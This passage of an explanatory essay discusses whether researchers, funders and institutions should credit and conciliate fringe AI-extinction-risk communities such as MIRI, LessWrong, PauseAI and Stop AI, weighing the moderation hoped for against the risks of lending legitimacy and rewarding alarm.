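# Praise, olive branches and moderation: how mainstream actors should treat fringe AI-risk communities

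## Which groups are called fringe, and what moderation would mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A handful of organisations and online communities, several of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, focus on this risk, and one has done so for more than twenty years. Many outsiders regard them as fringe, meaning outside respectable opinion. The word describes a group's standing, not whether it is right. Some critics use harsher words, such as "doomer" or "cult". Yet these communities have produced research, policy drafts and campaigns that outsiders publish or sign.

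Mainstream researchers, funders and institutions therefore have to decide whether to credit such work openly and whether to make other conciliatory gestures ("olive branches") towards the people behind it. One hope is that recognition would make the groups less extreme. The groups differ a good deal, so testing that hope requires knowing who they are and in what way each is extreme.

### Four communities

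The oldest of these groups is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute, and its first goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, by MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised that someone would have to make such a system's goals match human values. The institute turned most of its research to this alignment problem. From 2013 to 2018 its researchers worked on the underlying mathematics and ran workshops for outsiders. By 2020 its leaders doubted that the research would succeed in time, and since 2023 they have put much of their effort into warning the public and policymakers. They now call extinction the default outcome and want AI development to stop altogether until someone solves alignment.

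MIRI's staff have also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a long-standing scholarly society, published the paper in its proceedings. Publication is modest recognition, since reviewers can find a paper worth discussing without wanting the treaty.

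LessWrong is a forum with no programme of its own. Yudkowsky started it in 2009 with essays from an earlier blog. According to the EA Forum's entry on it, its purpose is to improve "epistemic and instrumental rationality", which means forming accurate beliefs and acting effectively on one's goals. People who gather around it call themselves rationalists. An old LessWrong About page lists existential risk among the "less mainstream" ideas they entertain, along with cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and defeating death. Because the forum publishes individuals' arguments, it is hard to identify a finding of its own that outsiders have adopted. Its clearest influence elsewhere is through its contributors. Mother Jones reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent one, held a seat on OpenAI's board in November 2026, though the credit for that goes to him and his later research,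 and only loosely to the forum.

PauseAI is a network of volunteer campaigners that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023. Its members protest, lobby politicians and inform the public. According to its *FAQ*, PauseAI wants an international treaty that would pause the largest general-purpose systems but leave almost all existing AI legal. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation.

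PauseAI's British branch produced the clearest case of work that outsiders used. In August 2025 it organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that Google had released in March without a safety evaluation report. Google had promised "public transparency" about testing at a summit in Seoul the year before. The signatories asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 lawmakers among the signatories; PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. The letter mentioned a 10% or greater chance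 of extinction, but the lawmakers could sign without favouring a pause, because they were asking for disclosure, and anyone could check Google's record on that against its own pledge.

Stop AI, which two former PauseAI activists set up in 2024, asks for far more. Its published proposal would have governments permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms any one person across all domains) and destroy every existing model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It would also outlaw all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and cap the training of neural networks at 10¹² arithmetic operations, which an ordinary gaming graphics card can perform in less than a second. Members have gone to jail for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

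Stop AI's record consists of protest, so there is little research or policy drafting to cite. Outsiders had most reason to value its warning about one of its own members. In November 2025 a senior member allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and said it had alerted the authorities and AI companies, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

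### Four ways of being extreme

"Extreme" can refer to a group's beliefs (how likely catastrophe is, and how soon), its demands, its tone or its tactics. Moderation means becoming less extreme in any of these, and a group can moderate one without changing the others. In late 2025, for example, Stop AI moderated its tone but not its demand. Its banners had read "AI Will Kill Us All", but under a new leader, Matthew Hall, it stopped talking only about extinction, because he thought that people who get too scared shut down. According to Morgan (2026), its goal was still a permanent international ban.

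"Sectarian" describes how a group runs itself, specifically whether it closes itself off, defers to a leader, punishes dissent or splits over purity. A group can have or lack these traits whether its beliefs are alarming or quite ordinary.

| Community | Beliefs | Demands | Tone | Tactics | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Extinction is the default outcome | Stop AI development until alignment is solved | Stark; its leaders' 2025 book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Research, books, interviews, policy drafts | Nonprofit with paid staff |
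| LessWrong | Members disagree; many take extinction seriously | None as a body | Long and argumentative | Writing and debate | Open forum with close social ties offline |
| PauseAI | Today's models are no existential threat; a later one will be | Treaty to pause frontier models | Blunt on substance, careful about appearances | Lawful protest and lobbying | Volunteer chapters, open meetings |
| Stop AI | No experiment can show that general AI will stay safe | Permanent ban; destroy existing general-purpose models | Confrontational, softer since late 2025 | Nonviolent lawbreaking | Small group; both founders gone after internal disputes |

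The beliefs of groups called "fringe" are closer to those of AI researchers than the label suggests. Aaron Scher of MIRI said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median estimate among surveyed AI researchers was something like a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. PauseAI's FAQ gives a median of 5% and a mean of about 14% for AI researchers in general. The figures differ, but by either account, belief in a real chance of extinction is common in the field. MIRI differs from most of the field in being nearly certain of extinction.

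The entry on PauseAI's tone leaves out a disagreement. In its statement of values, PauseAI promises not to sugarcoat its message and tells members to be "extra careful to not look crazy". It also warns them against "purity spirals". PauseAI US has a rougher reputation in some places. Under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a fundraising post on LessWrong, one commenter accused Elmore of personal attacks on him and others, while another had read her posts and liked many of them. These comments come from interested parties, and mainly show that the two organisations share a reputation because they share a name.

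Private oddness fits none of the columns. The journalist Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, grants that polyamory and sex parties in parts of the Berkeley rationalist scene put newcomers off, and argues that this is a poor reason for discounting what its members say about AI. (He donates to effective altruism, a neighbouring movement, and admits that he may be biased.)

None of the four groups advocates violence. Protesters with PauseAI pledge nonviolence, and Stop AI wrote in its proposal, "We will never turn violent." In April 2026, a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Both groups condemned the attack and said the man had never been a member, Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy to conflate people who want to destroy technology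 by force with people who want regulation or a pause. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt objected that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Even if she is right about how a group's tone affects listeners, that does not justify calling the group violent when its own tactics are entirely lawful.

### What counts as an olive branch

An olive branch is a voluntary conciliatory gesture, and such gestures differ mostly in how much the giver risks or gives up. An accurate citation carries almost no risk. Public praise carries a little more, because onlookers notice it. Invitations and shared platforms go further: Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook, and Brando Benifei, a chief architect of the EU's AI Act, spoke at a public conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Nate Soares of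 MIRI appeared with Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, at a CNBC summit for chief executives, which MIRI publicized in *Announcing* (2026). Joint papers, jobs and grants commit the giver more. A truce costs no money but binds both sides to stop attacking each other in public.

A gesture is conciliatory only if the giver and the recipient are divided in some way and the giver means to reach across that divide. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, but its money isn't conciliatory because the two are already allies, and the institute wrote the 2023 open letter that gave PauseAI its name. Reviewers who accept a MIRI paper on its merits are doing their ordinary job, and lawmakers who sign a letter may just agree with it.

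### Deserving credit and being changed by it

Arguments for olive branches often conflate two claims. The first is that good work deserves credit, which a reader can settle by checking whether the work is sound and whether others have relied on it. This claim would hold even if the people who did the work never changed their minds about anything. The second is that credit makes those people more moderate. Testing this causal prediction means comparing groups that received recognition with similar groups that did not, on a stated dimension. No known study has done this for an AI-risk community.

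MIRI's recent history fits the first claim but doesn't support the second. Since 2023 its people have spoken at political forums, published a bestseller, placed work in an academic venue and shared a stage at a business summit, yet the institute still asks for a complete stop. With only one case and no comparison, we can't rule out that MIRI would have hardened further if everyone had ignored it. In its own account of its history, MIRI attributes its turn to public warning to the slow progress of alignment research and the interest that ChatGPT aroused, and hardly mentions how outsiders treated it.

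Praise might also moderate a group whose work is poor. Someone who cared only about moderation would then have a reason to give praise that someone who cared about accuracy would withhold. PauseAI keeps the two matters apart when it gives credit. In its FAQ, it applauds OpenAI for taking extinction risk seriously and then explains why its members still protest against the company.

### The mainstream moved in 2026

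Moderation is easy to misread when mainstream views are also changing, and in the autumn of 2026 they changed quickly. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced this remark alongside warnings from other laboratory staff. The next day Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that another Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", as Prospect recounts. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the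 very near term.

Later that autumn Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a post that people could lose control of self-improving systems and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported his post and the response of Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, who called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Her demands are close to those of PauseAI and MIRI. In November TVW, a broadcaster in Washington state, introduced a programme on regulation by saying that leaders as well as employees of major AI companies had raised concerns about the pace of development.

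The heads of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had already signed a statement in 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The forecasts of imminent catastrophe and the calls to slow down are newer, and not everyone accepts either. Mother Jones noted that a catastrophe within months remained an outlier's forecast even among people who fear AI takeover. Wang did not ask for a halt, and President Trump chose voluntary testing over a mandate.

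Many critics reject the warnings. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, reads them as advertising for the technology's power, and Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says they draw attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Both may be right about motives or effects, but they don't dispute who is now issuing the warnings, and Lennard's title includes tech chief executives in that group.

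Evidence that a group has moderated has to come from its own record, as a dated change in its beliefs, demands, tone or tactics. A narrower gap between the group and the mainstream is not enough, because the mainstream may have moved. The gap between MIRI and the large laboratories would look narrower in late 2026 than at the start of the decade. But over those years MIRI went from research to demanding a full stop, while senior people at the laboratories came to speak more as MIRI does, so the narrower gap doesn't show that outreach or recognition moderated MIRI.

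## The case for crediting good work and offering olive branches

The case for conciliation rests on five arguments. The arguments from accuracy and the practical value of contact don't depend on anyone becoming more moderate. Those from incentives, respect and a group's internal politics rely on the further claim that recognition changes how the group behaves.

### Five arguments

Accuracy requires researchers to cite the people whose ideas they use, whatever else those people believe. Leaving out the citation misinforms readers about where the idea came from and, over time, about whose judgement to trust. Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, describes learning this late. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and then wrote in Vox that the movement's growing interest in AI might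 be a serious wrong turn. He now says he was plainly wrong. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already have been preparing for it, and he distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. The people he met at the conference included Chris Olah, who more or less founded mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), and Buck Shlegeris, who later founded the safety organisation Redwood Research.

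Matthews credits these people only with being right to take seriously the idea that AI could become hugely important. They disagreed with each other about how dangerous it was. He also has a stake, since he now works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded AI safety for years. Some of his readers doubted that the safety movement had achieved much, because companies selling AI have their own reasons to want to understand and control it. One suggested that early work on AI risk had made the race between laboratories start sooner. Another replied that forecasting AI's progress correctly was a big deal even if the movement had done nothing else. The argument from accuracy is consistent with all of this, because it justifies only as much credit as the evidence supports, and a group may deserve credit for a forecast but none for its research.

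Selective praise can also encourage the behavior it rewards. In Slate Star Codex's *The Economic Perspective On Moral Standards* (2018), Scott Alexander compares society's standard for being a good person to a sales target, which motivates a salesman only if he could plausibly hit it or miss it. Alexander was writing about individual morality, but his reasoning applies fairly easily to fringe groups. If journalists and academics respond with equal scorn to a group's draft treaty, its letter about a company's broken promise and its blockade of an office, the group gains no outside standing by choosing the treaty or the letter. Refusing to cite its members until they renounce their belief in extinction fails too, because sincere believers can't meet that condition. Praising the letter but not the blockade at least gives them a reason to write more letters.

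People who feel respected can admit mistakes more easily. A MIRI researcher who concedes an error can expect people who call the institute a cult to quote the concession as proof, and people who have credited her earlier work to treat it as an ordinary correction. Psychologists have run experiments on respect and openness, though not on AI-risk groups, and the closest AI example is an anecdote about a critic of those groups. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Andrew Critch (2023) recalls that he once found the views of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thoughtful and reasonable. He says that numerous safety advocates were incredibly rude to LeCun between roughly 2015 and 2020, and that LeCun's public statements on AI risk later got much worse. Critch blames many of LeCun's opponents for this. He may be right, but LeCun could also have become blunter because the claims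 he rejected were gaining support. Critch also disagrees with LeCun, so he may not be a neutral judge of whether the statements got worse.

Recognition may strengthen a group's moderates against its hardliners. When a careful policy paper wins its author a meeting with officials, she has something to show colleagues who think politeness is a waste of time. If the paper gets the same mockery as a stunt, those colleagues look right. The inclusion-moderation hypothesis in political science, which holds that radical parties become less radical once they can take part in normal politics, relies partly on this mechanism.

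The argument depends on a group's members disagreeing with each other, and LessWrong's members do. In the comments on Critch's LessWrong post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026), one person said that no compromise was possible with people who insist on building superintelligence, and that those who won't stop are enemies. Another asked for language that condemns what people do without calling them evil. A third complained that the whole community had become too radicalised, and someone replied that he was generalising from a single person whose comments had met heavy disagreement. An outsider who quoted only the first commenter would misdescribe the forum and make things harder for the people arguing with him.

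Contact also brings information and allies, even if it changes no one. A company that has a working relationship with Stop AI is more likely to believe a warning like the one the group gave about its own member in 2025. Allies need to agree on only one measure. Critch hoped, for instance, that sanctions on Microsoft for reckless releases would appeal to people who have no interest in extinction risk.

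Another benefit is access to methods that a field lacks. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The researchers broadly agreed that studying real people yields valuable evidence about AI's harms, but the technical ones tended to value such studies less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Yet many technically minded interviewees criticised reducing harm to a single score, a problem that colleagues trained in interviews and fieldwork could help with. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so their sample is probably friendlier to collaboration than either field as a whole.

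### How praise would have to work

For praise to moderate a group, four things have to happen in sequence:

1. The group notices the praise.
2. It values the opinion of whoever gave it.
3. It takes the praise as approval of its constructive work, and not of its extremity.
4. It can change without losing its members.

The whole sequence is less likely than any single step in it. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four happening would be about 41% (0.8⁴). The 80% figure is only illustrative, and it is surely too high for some groups.

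Fringe communities may not notice when they are praised. Few campaigners read the related-work section of a conference paper. Nobody at LessWrong accepts compliments on the forum's behalf, so praise for "the rationalists" reaches only the members who happen to see it. Members may also overlook a friendly remark among everything else people write about the group that week.

Members may discount praise because of who gave it. The commenter who regards builders of superintelligence as enemies would see a compliment from OpenAI as worthless, or as a sign that someone had softened their opposition. Members would probably take praise more seriously from a known sceptic with no money in AI.

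Praise can also be given for the wrong thing. In Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen offered "Kudos" to these communities for their remarkable influence. He was responding to a LessWrong user who wrote that the communities had played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and who, though quite uncertain, would have felt better about a world in which none of the three existed. So Cowen was congratulating people on something that at least one of them regretted. In the same post he called them "Doomsters" and said that they were in effect the greatest accelerationists. Praise of this kind seems unlikely to moderate anyone.

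Even when a group understands praise correctly, the praise can make it more confident in its most extreme belief. A MIRI employee who reads Matthews might reasonably conclude that the community's unpopular forecasts deserve more weight, including its forecast of extinction, because being right early is some evidence of good judgement. Giving accurate credit can therefore conflict with the hope of moderating a group. Praise for a particular piece of work, such as PauseAI UK's letter about safety reports, carries less of this risk than praise for having been right all along.

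Leaders who want to soften may be unable to. People join PauseAI because they want a pause, and if its leaders dropped that demand in return for invitations, some members would leave, perhaps for a harsher group. (Former PauseAI activists founded Stop AI.) LessWrong has a different obstacle. A commenter on Critch's enmity post wrote that many people hold undistorted truth-seeking sacred, and warned that optimising for anything else, even a little, can turn them against you. If a writer there lowered her estimate of extinction risk because someone had been kind to her, her readers would be right to trust her less. If praise moderates anything, it will probably be tone and tactics, which are easier to change for social reasons than beliefs are.

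### Who has argued for conciliation, and towards whom

The best-known appeals come from inside the AI-risk world, and most of them ask its members to be kinder to outsiders. Critch, a mathematician and former MIRI research fellow, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organisation. In his May 2023 post he put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%, and he was an early signatory of that year's open letter calling for a pause. Yet he also wrote that the world was vilifying OpenAI too much.

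Critch reasoned that OpenAI had given critics more to attack than other laboratories had, because it had released products and made public statements. If critics concentrate their attacks on the company that says the most, he argued, other companies learn to say less, and the public knows less about the risk. He also thought May 2023 was a poor time for protests, because some laboratories were just then moving towards acknowledging the danger, though he defended people's right to protest. He did not extend this goodwill to Microsoft, which he wrote should probably be banned from training large AI models.

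In a 2026 post about hostility in general, Critch argues that promoting enmity leads to conflict, and conflict to catastrophe. By promoting enmity he means drawing attention to hatred between two parties in a way that makes the hatred more likely. It comes in degrees. Someone who answers a private question about two leaders with "I'm not sure" is not doing it at all, while someone who tells one leader in a high-profile post that the other wants to destroy him is doing it strongly. His public example is a tweet in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch thinks this is false, but his main complaint is that hardly anyone asked whether it was helpful to say.

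Several commenters thought that discussing enmity openly might be worthwhile. One pointed out that enmity can be one-sided, and that a warning may help the side that hasn't noticed. Another thought the relationship between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had very likely gone beyond ordinary competition. Policymakers make plans that assume the laboratories will cooperate, and silence about this would leave them misinformed. Critch doesn't answer these objections. He claims only that a path from enmity to catastrophe exists, and says it is hard to judge whether the benefits of open discussion outweigh that risk.

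In *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community*, Christopher King urged other rationalists to send appreciative emails like those he had written to two prominent critics, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. The condemnations came from critics who use the acronym TESCREAL to group rationalism with transhumanism, longtermism and several other movements. King told Gebru that he had found her paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* insightful, particularly on the human decisions behind AI. He praised an editorial by Bender while saying that he disagreed with parts of it. He also apologised for people in his own community who had treated the two critics harshly.

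King records no reply from either woman, so we can learn little from the proposal about whether such gestures work, but it does show how easily a sincere one can go wrong. He also encouraged rationalists to join AI ethics groups, and to do so openly so that people would see it as bridge-building and not infiltration. But his stated reason was that it would be good to make such groups "more rational". Gebru might well have found the email gracious, then changed her mind after reading that in his post.

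None of these examples shows the mainstream praising the fringe. Critch was asking worried people to go easier on a powerful company, and King was writing to critics who regarded his own community as a collection of cults. The reasoning about incentives still applies best. MIRI publishes the text of its treaty, and PauseAI sets out its demands in a public FAQ, so both give critics plenty to attack. If they are only ridiculed for this candour, they may learn to keep their demands quiet, which would look like moderation from outside. King's habit of naming the paper he admired is also useful here, since it makes clearer what is being praised.

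Praise matters more when the giver has higher status than the recipient. A friendly email from a LessWrong user doesn't improve Gebru's reputation, and OpenAI doesn't need rationalists' approval. Praise from a leading university or a government would matter much more to MIRI and so have a better chance of affecting its behaviour, but it would also expose the giver to more criticism.

### What divides ethics and safety researchers

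The argument for contact assumes that estranged groups have something to offer each other. The publication records of AI ethics and AI safety researchers, who have been at odds for years, allow a partial check of this assumption. Ethics researchers focus on present harms such as discrimination, while safety researchers focus on making systems reliable and preventing catastrophe. Many ethics researchers think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting.

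In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish four ways the two fields can deal with each other and count how often each occurs.

| Form of engagement | What it involves | What it can achieve | What it risks | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | Exposes hidden assumptions and who decides what counts as serious work | Personal attacks and entrenchment | 32 |
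| Disengagement | Leaving the other side's arguments alone | Keeps attention on the work and protects funding from political fights | Caricatures go uncorrected | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Sharing venues while pursuing separate agendas | Broad coalitions and a united front towards regulators | Duplicated work; borrowing the other side's concerns as cover | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Stating disagreements openly and working together on chosen problems | Joint evaluations, standards and policy proposals | Blurring real disagreements and diluting policy | 59 |

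They collected 3,555 papers. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the other 1,780 were safety papers from an existing dataset and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measured how seriously the paper dealt with the other field's positions, and "integration" measured how far it combined the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. Papers high on both are classed as critical bridging, and papers low on both as disengagement. Confrontation means high engagement with low integration, and coexistence means low engagement with high integration. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

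Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves as a check. Their agreement with the model was mediocre at first (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures are not an independent test of the model.

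By this count, 95.4% of the papers are disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they also count papers that had no reason to mention the other field, such as a paper on corrupted training data that never brings up fairness.

Few papers engage with the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront it (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to bridge the two fields (2.14% against 1.19%). Among papers that mention the other field, roughly 5% on each side did so to bridge the two.

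To find where the fields overlap, one author labelled the papers by the risks they address and the remedies they propose, using categories from both fields. Both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use, and both try to work out how a system could learn human values. They overlap most directly on value alignment, but they also fight over it. About 31% of both the bridging papers and the confrontational ones propose work on moral reasoning, against 10% of disengaged papers. No bridging or confrontational paper dealt with making models robust against attack, while a fifth of disengaged papers did. So a shared problem gives people a reason to talk, but it doesn't determine whether they will cooperate or quarrel.

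Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked co-authors among the 4,564 people who had at least two papers in the set. Of those links, 83.1% joined authors in the same field. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between them depends on a small number of brokers.

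Roytburg and Miller's own comparisons make the divide look less dramatic. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random across the same network, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths, so most of that concentration comes from the common pattern of a few researchers having a great many co-authors. They found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% under random labels. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but their word for it, "schism", seems strong.

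Both studies are relevant to the argument for contact, but neither addresses moderation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose to study connections between research problems and left connections between communities to sociologists, though they expect the first to encourage the second. They note that the papers they studied may not reflect what happens on forums such as LessWrong, and Roytburg and Miller left out preprints. Campaigners such as PauseAI don't work mainly through research papers, so MIRI is the fringe group most likely to fit the comparison.

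Roytburg and Miller recommend gestures that take more effort than praise. They want joint conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also propose shared tests. For example, a model might pass only if it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups of people fairly. A MIRI researcher could help design such a test with someone who thinks extinction talk is a distraction, and neither would have to concede anything about extinction first.

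## The case for keeping a distance

A professor who dislikes PauseAI's politics can decline to praise the group, refuse to deal with it, or condemn it in public. If she only declines to praise it, she can still cite its work, answer its emails and argue with its members on a panel. Refusing to deal with the group rules those things out, and it becomes ostracism when many people do it together. Condemnation is a public accusation, so she needs evidence for it.

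The usual objections to olive branches are good reasons not to praise fringe AI-risk communities, but much weaker reasons to shun or condemn anyone in them. Some of their sharpest critics argue with them at length.

### Lending legitimacy

Praise for one piece of work can make a group's other claims look respectable. If a university publicises MIRI's draft treaty as careful policy work, some onlookers will assume that the university also takes MIRI's claims about near-certain extinction seriously. This is an example of legitimation, which means making a group appear acceptable to onlookers by treating it as a normal participant.

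Maréchal (2026) describes something similar on a much larger scale in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*. She argues that mainstream commentators now treat it as settled that AI is the most transformative technology of all time and that people can only adapt to it, while they avoid discussing the stranger beliefs behind this view. Her opening example is SpaceX, which sold shares in June 2026 partly on the promise of superintelligence, so her criticism covers people who sell AI as well as people who fear it. It also applies to anyone who plans to praise a group's best work and say nothing about the rest, because that silence helps to hide the group's odder premises.

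Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, worries most that these communities inspire people to build superintelligence by spreading the belief, which AI companies share, that it is achievable and supremely powerful (*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, 2025). Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to the institute now called MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, whom Landau-Taylor calls the most important rationalist donor, was also an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference months before co-founding OpenAI with others. In 2017, Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI. In 2021, Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, citing rationalist ideas about alignment.

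Landau-Taylor says he raised this danger in 2013 with two rationalist leaders, one of whom then headed MIRI. Both accepted that a campaign to raise awareness might speed up the research they feared, and neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh that risk. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) made a similar charge, that people who warn of extinction are among the industry's biggest champions.

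He expects governments to repeat the pattern. He predicts that once American officials believe AI will decide the future, they will fund it for military purposes instead of regulating it to a halt. He adds that the movement has no agreed policy to offer them. Its members disagree about whether requiring models to pass safety benchmarks would help or create false comfort, and about whether to seek export controls against China or a treaty with it. Opportunists can therefore use the movement's credibility for their own ends, and praising "the AI safety movement" in general would give them more of it to use.

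People who feared AI helped to start companies that many of them now oppose. The history is weaker evidence that AI would have arrived much later without them, since those companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to exist. His prediction about governments looks partly right. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, reports that the Trump administration has cut regulation in pursuit of AI supremacy over China, and that the government now uses AI in military operations. But a president who wants to beat China could adopt that policy without any warning about extinction.

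Landau-Taylor also doubts that delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse at handling hard problems. A commenter on the EA Forum agreed with parts of his essay, *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, but defended slowing down. The commenter argued that dangerous AI will probably do visible damage before it can wipe anyone out, and that slower progress would leave more time to learn from that damage. Alignment research might also accumulate during a delay, even if governments got worse. PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind asked only for disclosure, so a reader can credit it without settling this dispute.

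The best reply to the legitimacy objection is to credit a specific result and state the disagreement in the same text. Landau-Taylor does this himself, and nobody who finishes his essay could mistake his praise for an endorsement. He calls Yudkowsky's plan to halt AI until humans have engineered smarter humans a bad one, but says it is the only political proposal of its kind whose conclusion follows from its premises. He finds useful mental practices in Yudkowsky's early essays, and even says that the philosophical arguments about the danger are strong enough to justify technical research.

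This method doesn't help with onlookers who see only a headline or a logo. A university that puts MIRI's name on a conference poster has no room there to explain its reservations, so the objection is stronger against shared platforms than against citations. The objection is also weaker now than it was ten years ago, because senior people at AI companies issued their own warnings in 2026, and one academic's footnote would add little to the public's belief that AI is powerful.

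### The cost to the person who praises

Stigma by association is the loss of standing that people suffer when others connect them with a discredited group. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* shows how loose that connection can be. After the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, the article blamed a "Doomer" coalition in which it included Yudkowsky, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which it misnamed the "Center for AI Studies". The suspect had little connection to any organisation. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages. Dossier acknowledged that investigators had not confirmed a motive.

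Dossier cited the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction as evidence of the coalition's extremism, though Altman, the victim of the attack, had signed it. An accusation broad enough to include him could certainly include a lecturer who once praised PauseAI. Dossier is a partisan outlet, but someone can still lose a grant because of unfair criticism.

Sometimes the risk comes from the group itself, and a small group with a few dominant members is risky to vouch for. In November 2025, according to Techdirt, callers told the San Francisco police that Sam Kirchner, a senior member of Stop AI, had threatened to go to OpenAI offices and "murder people". Stop AI itself denounced him. An academic who had publicly admired the group in October would have had to defend that praise in November, although she could not have foreseen the alleged threat.

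These risks are real, and they are greater for some people than for others. A tenured professor can withstand a hostile article more easily than a doctoral student or a civil servant can, so it would be unfair to demand the same public gestures from all of them. But a personal reason for staying quiet has nothing to do with whether the work is good. If fifty researchers privately find a paper useful and none of them says so, everyone else will reasonably conclude that it isn't.

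Precise credit is also easier to defend. A researcher can more easily tell a dean that they cited a group's account of Google's missing safety report than that they admire Stop AI. Organisations with no stake in the groups can help by describing them accurately. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, distinguishes campaigners from violent extremists and says that initiatives like Pause AI and Stop AI "reflect genuine public concern, not extremism". This assessment covers the groups' concerns in general and may not apply to every member.

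### Rewarding alarm

Suppose that an AI company ignores PauseAI's letters for a year, then offers Stop AI a meeting the week after its members block the company's doors. Campaigners in both groups will learn that blocking doors works better than writing letters. On this view, an olive branch can make a group's tactics more extreme. Journalists can do the same to its beliefs and tone if they quote whoever gives the most frightening forecast.

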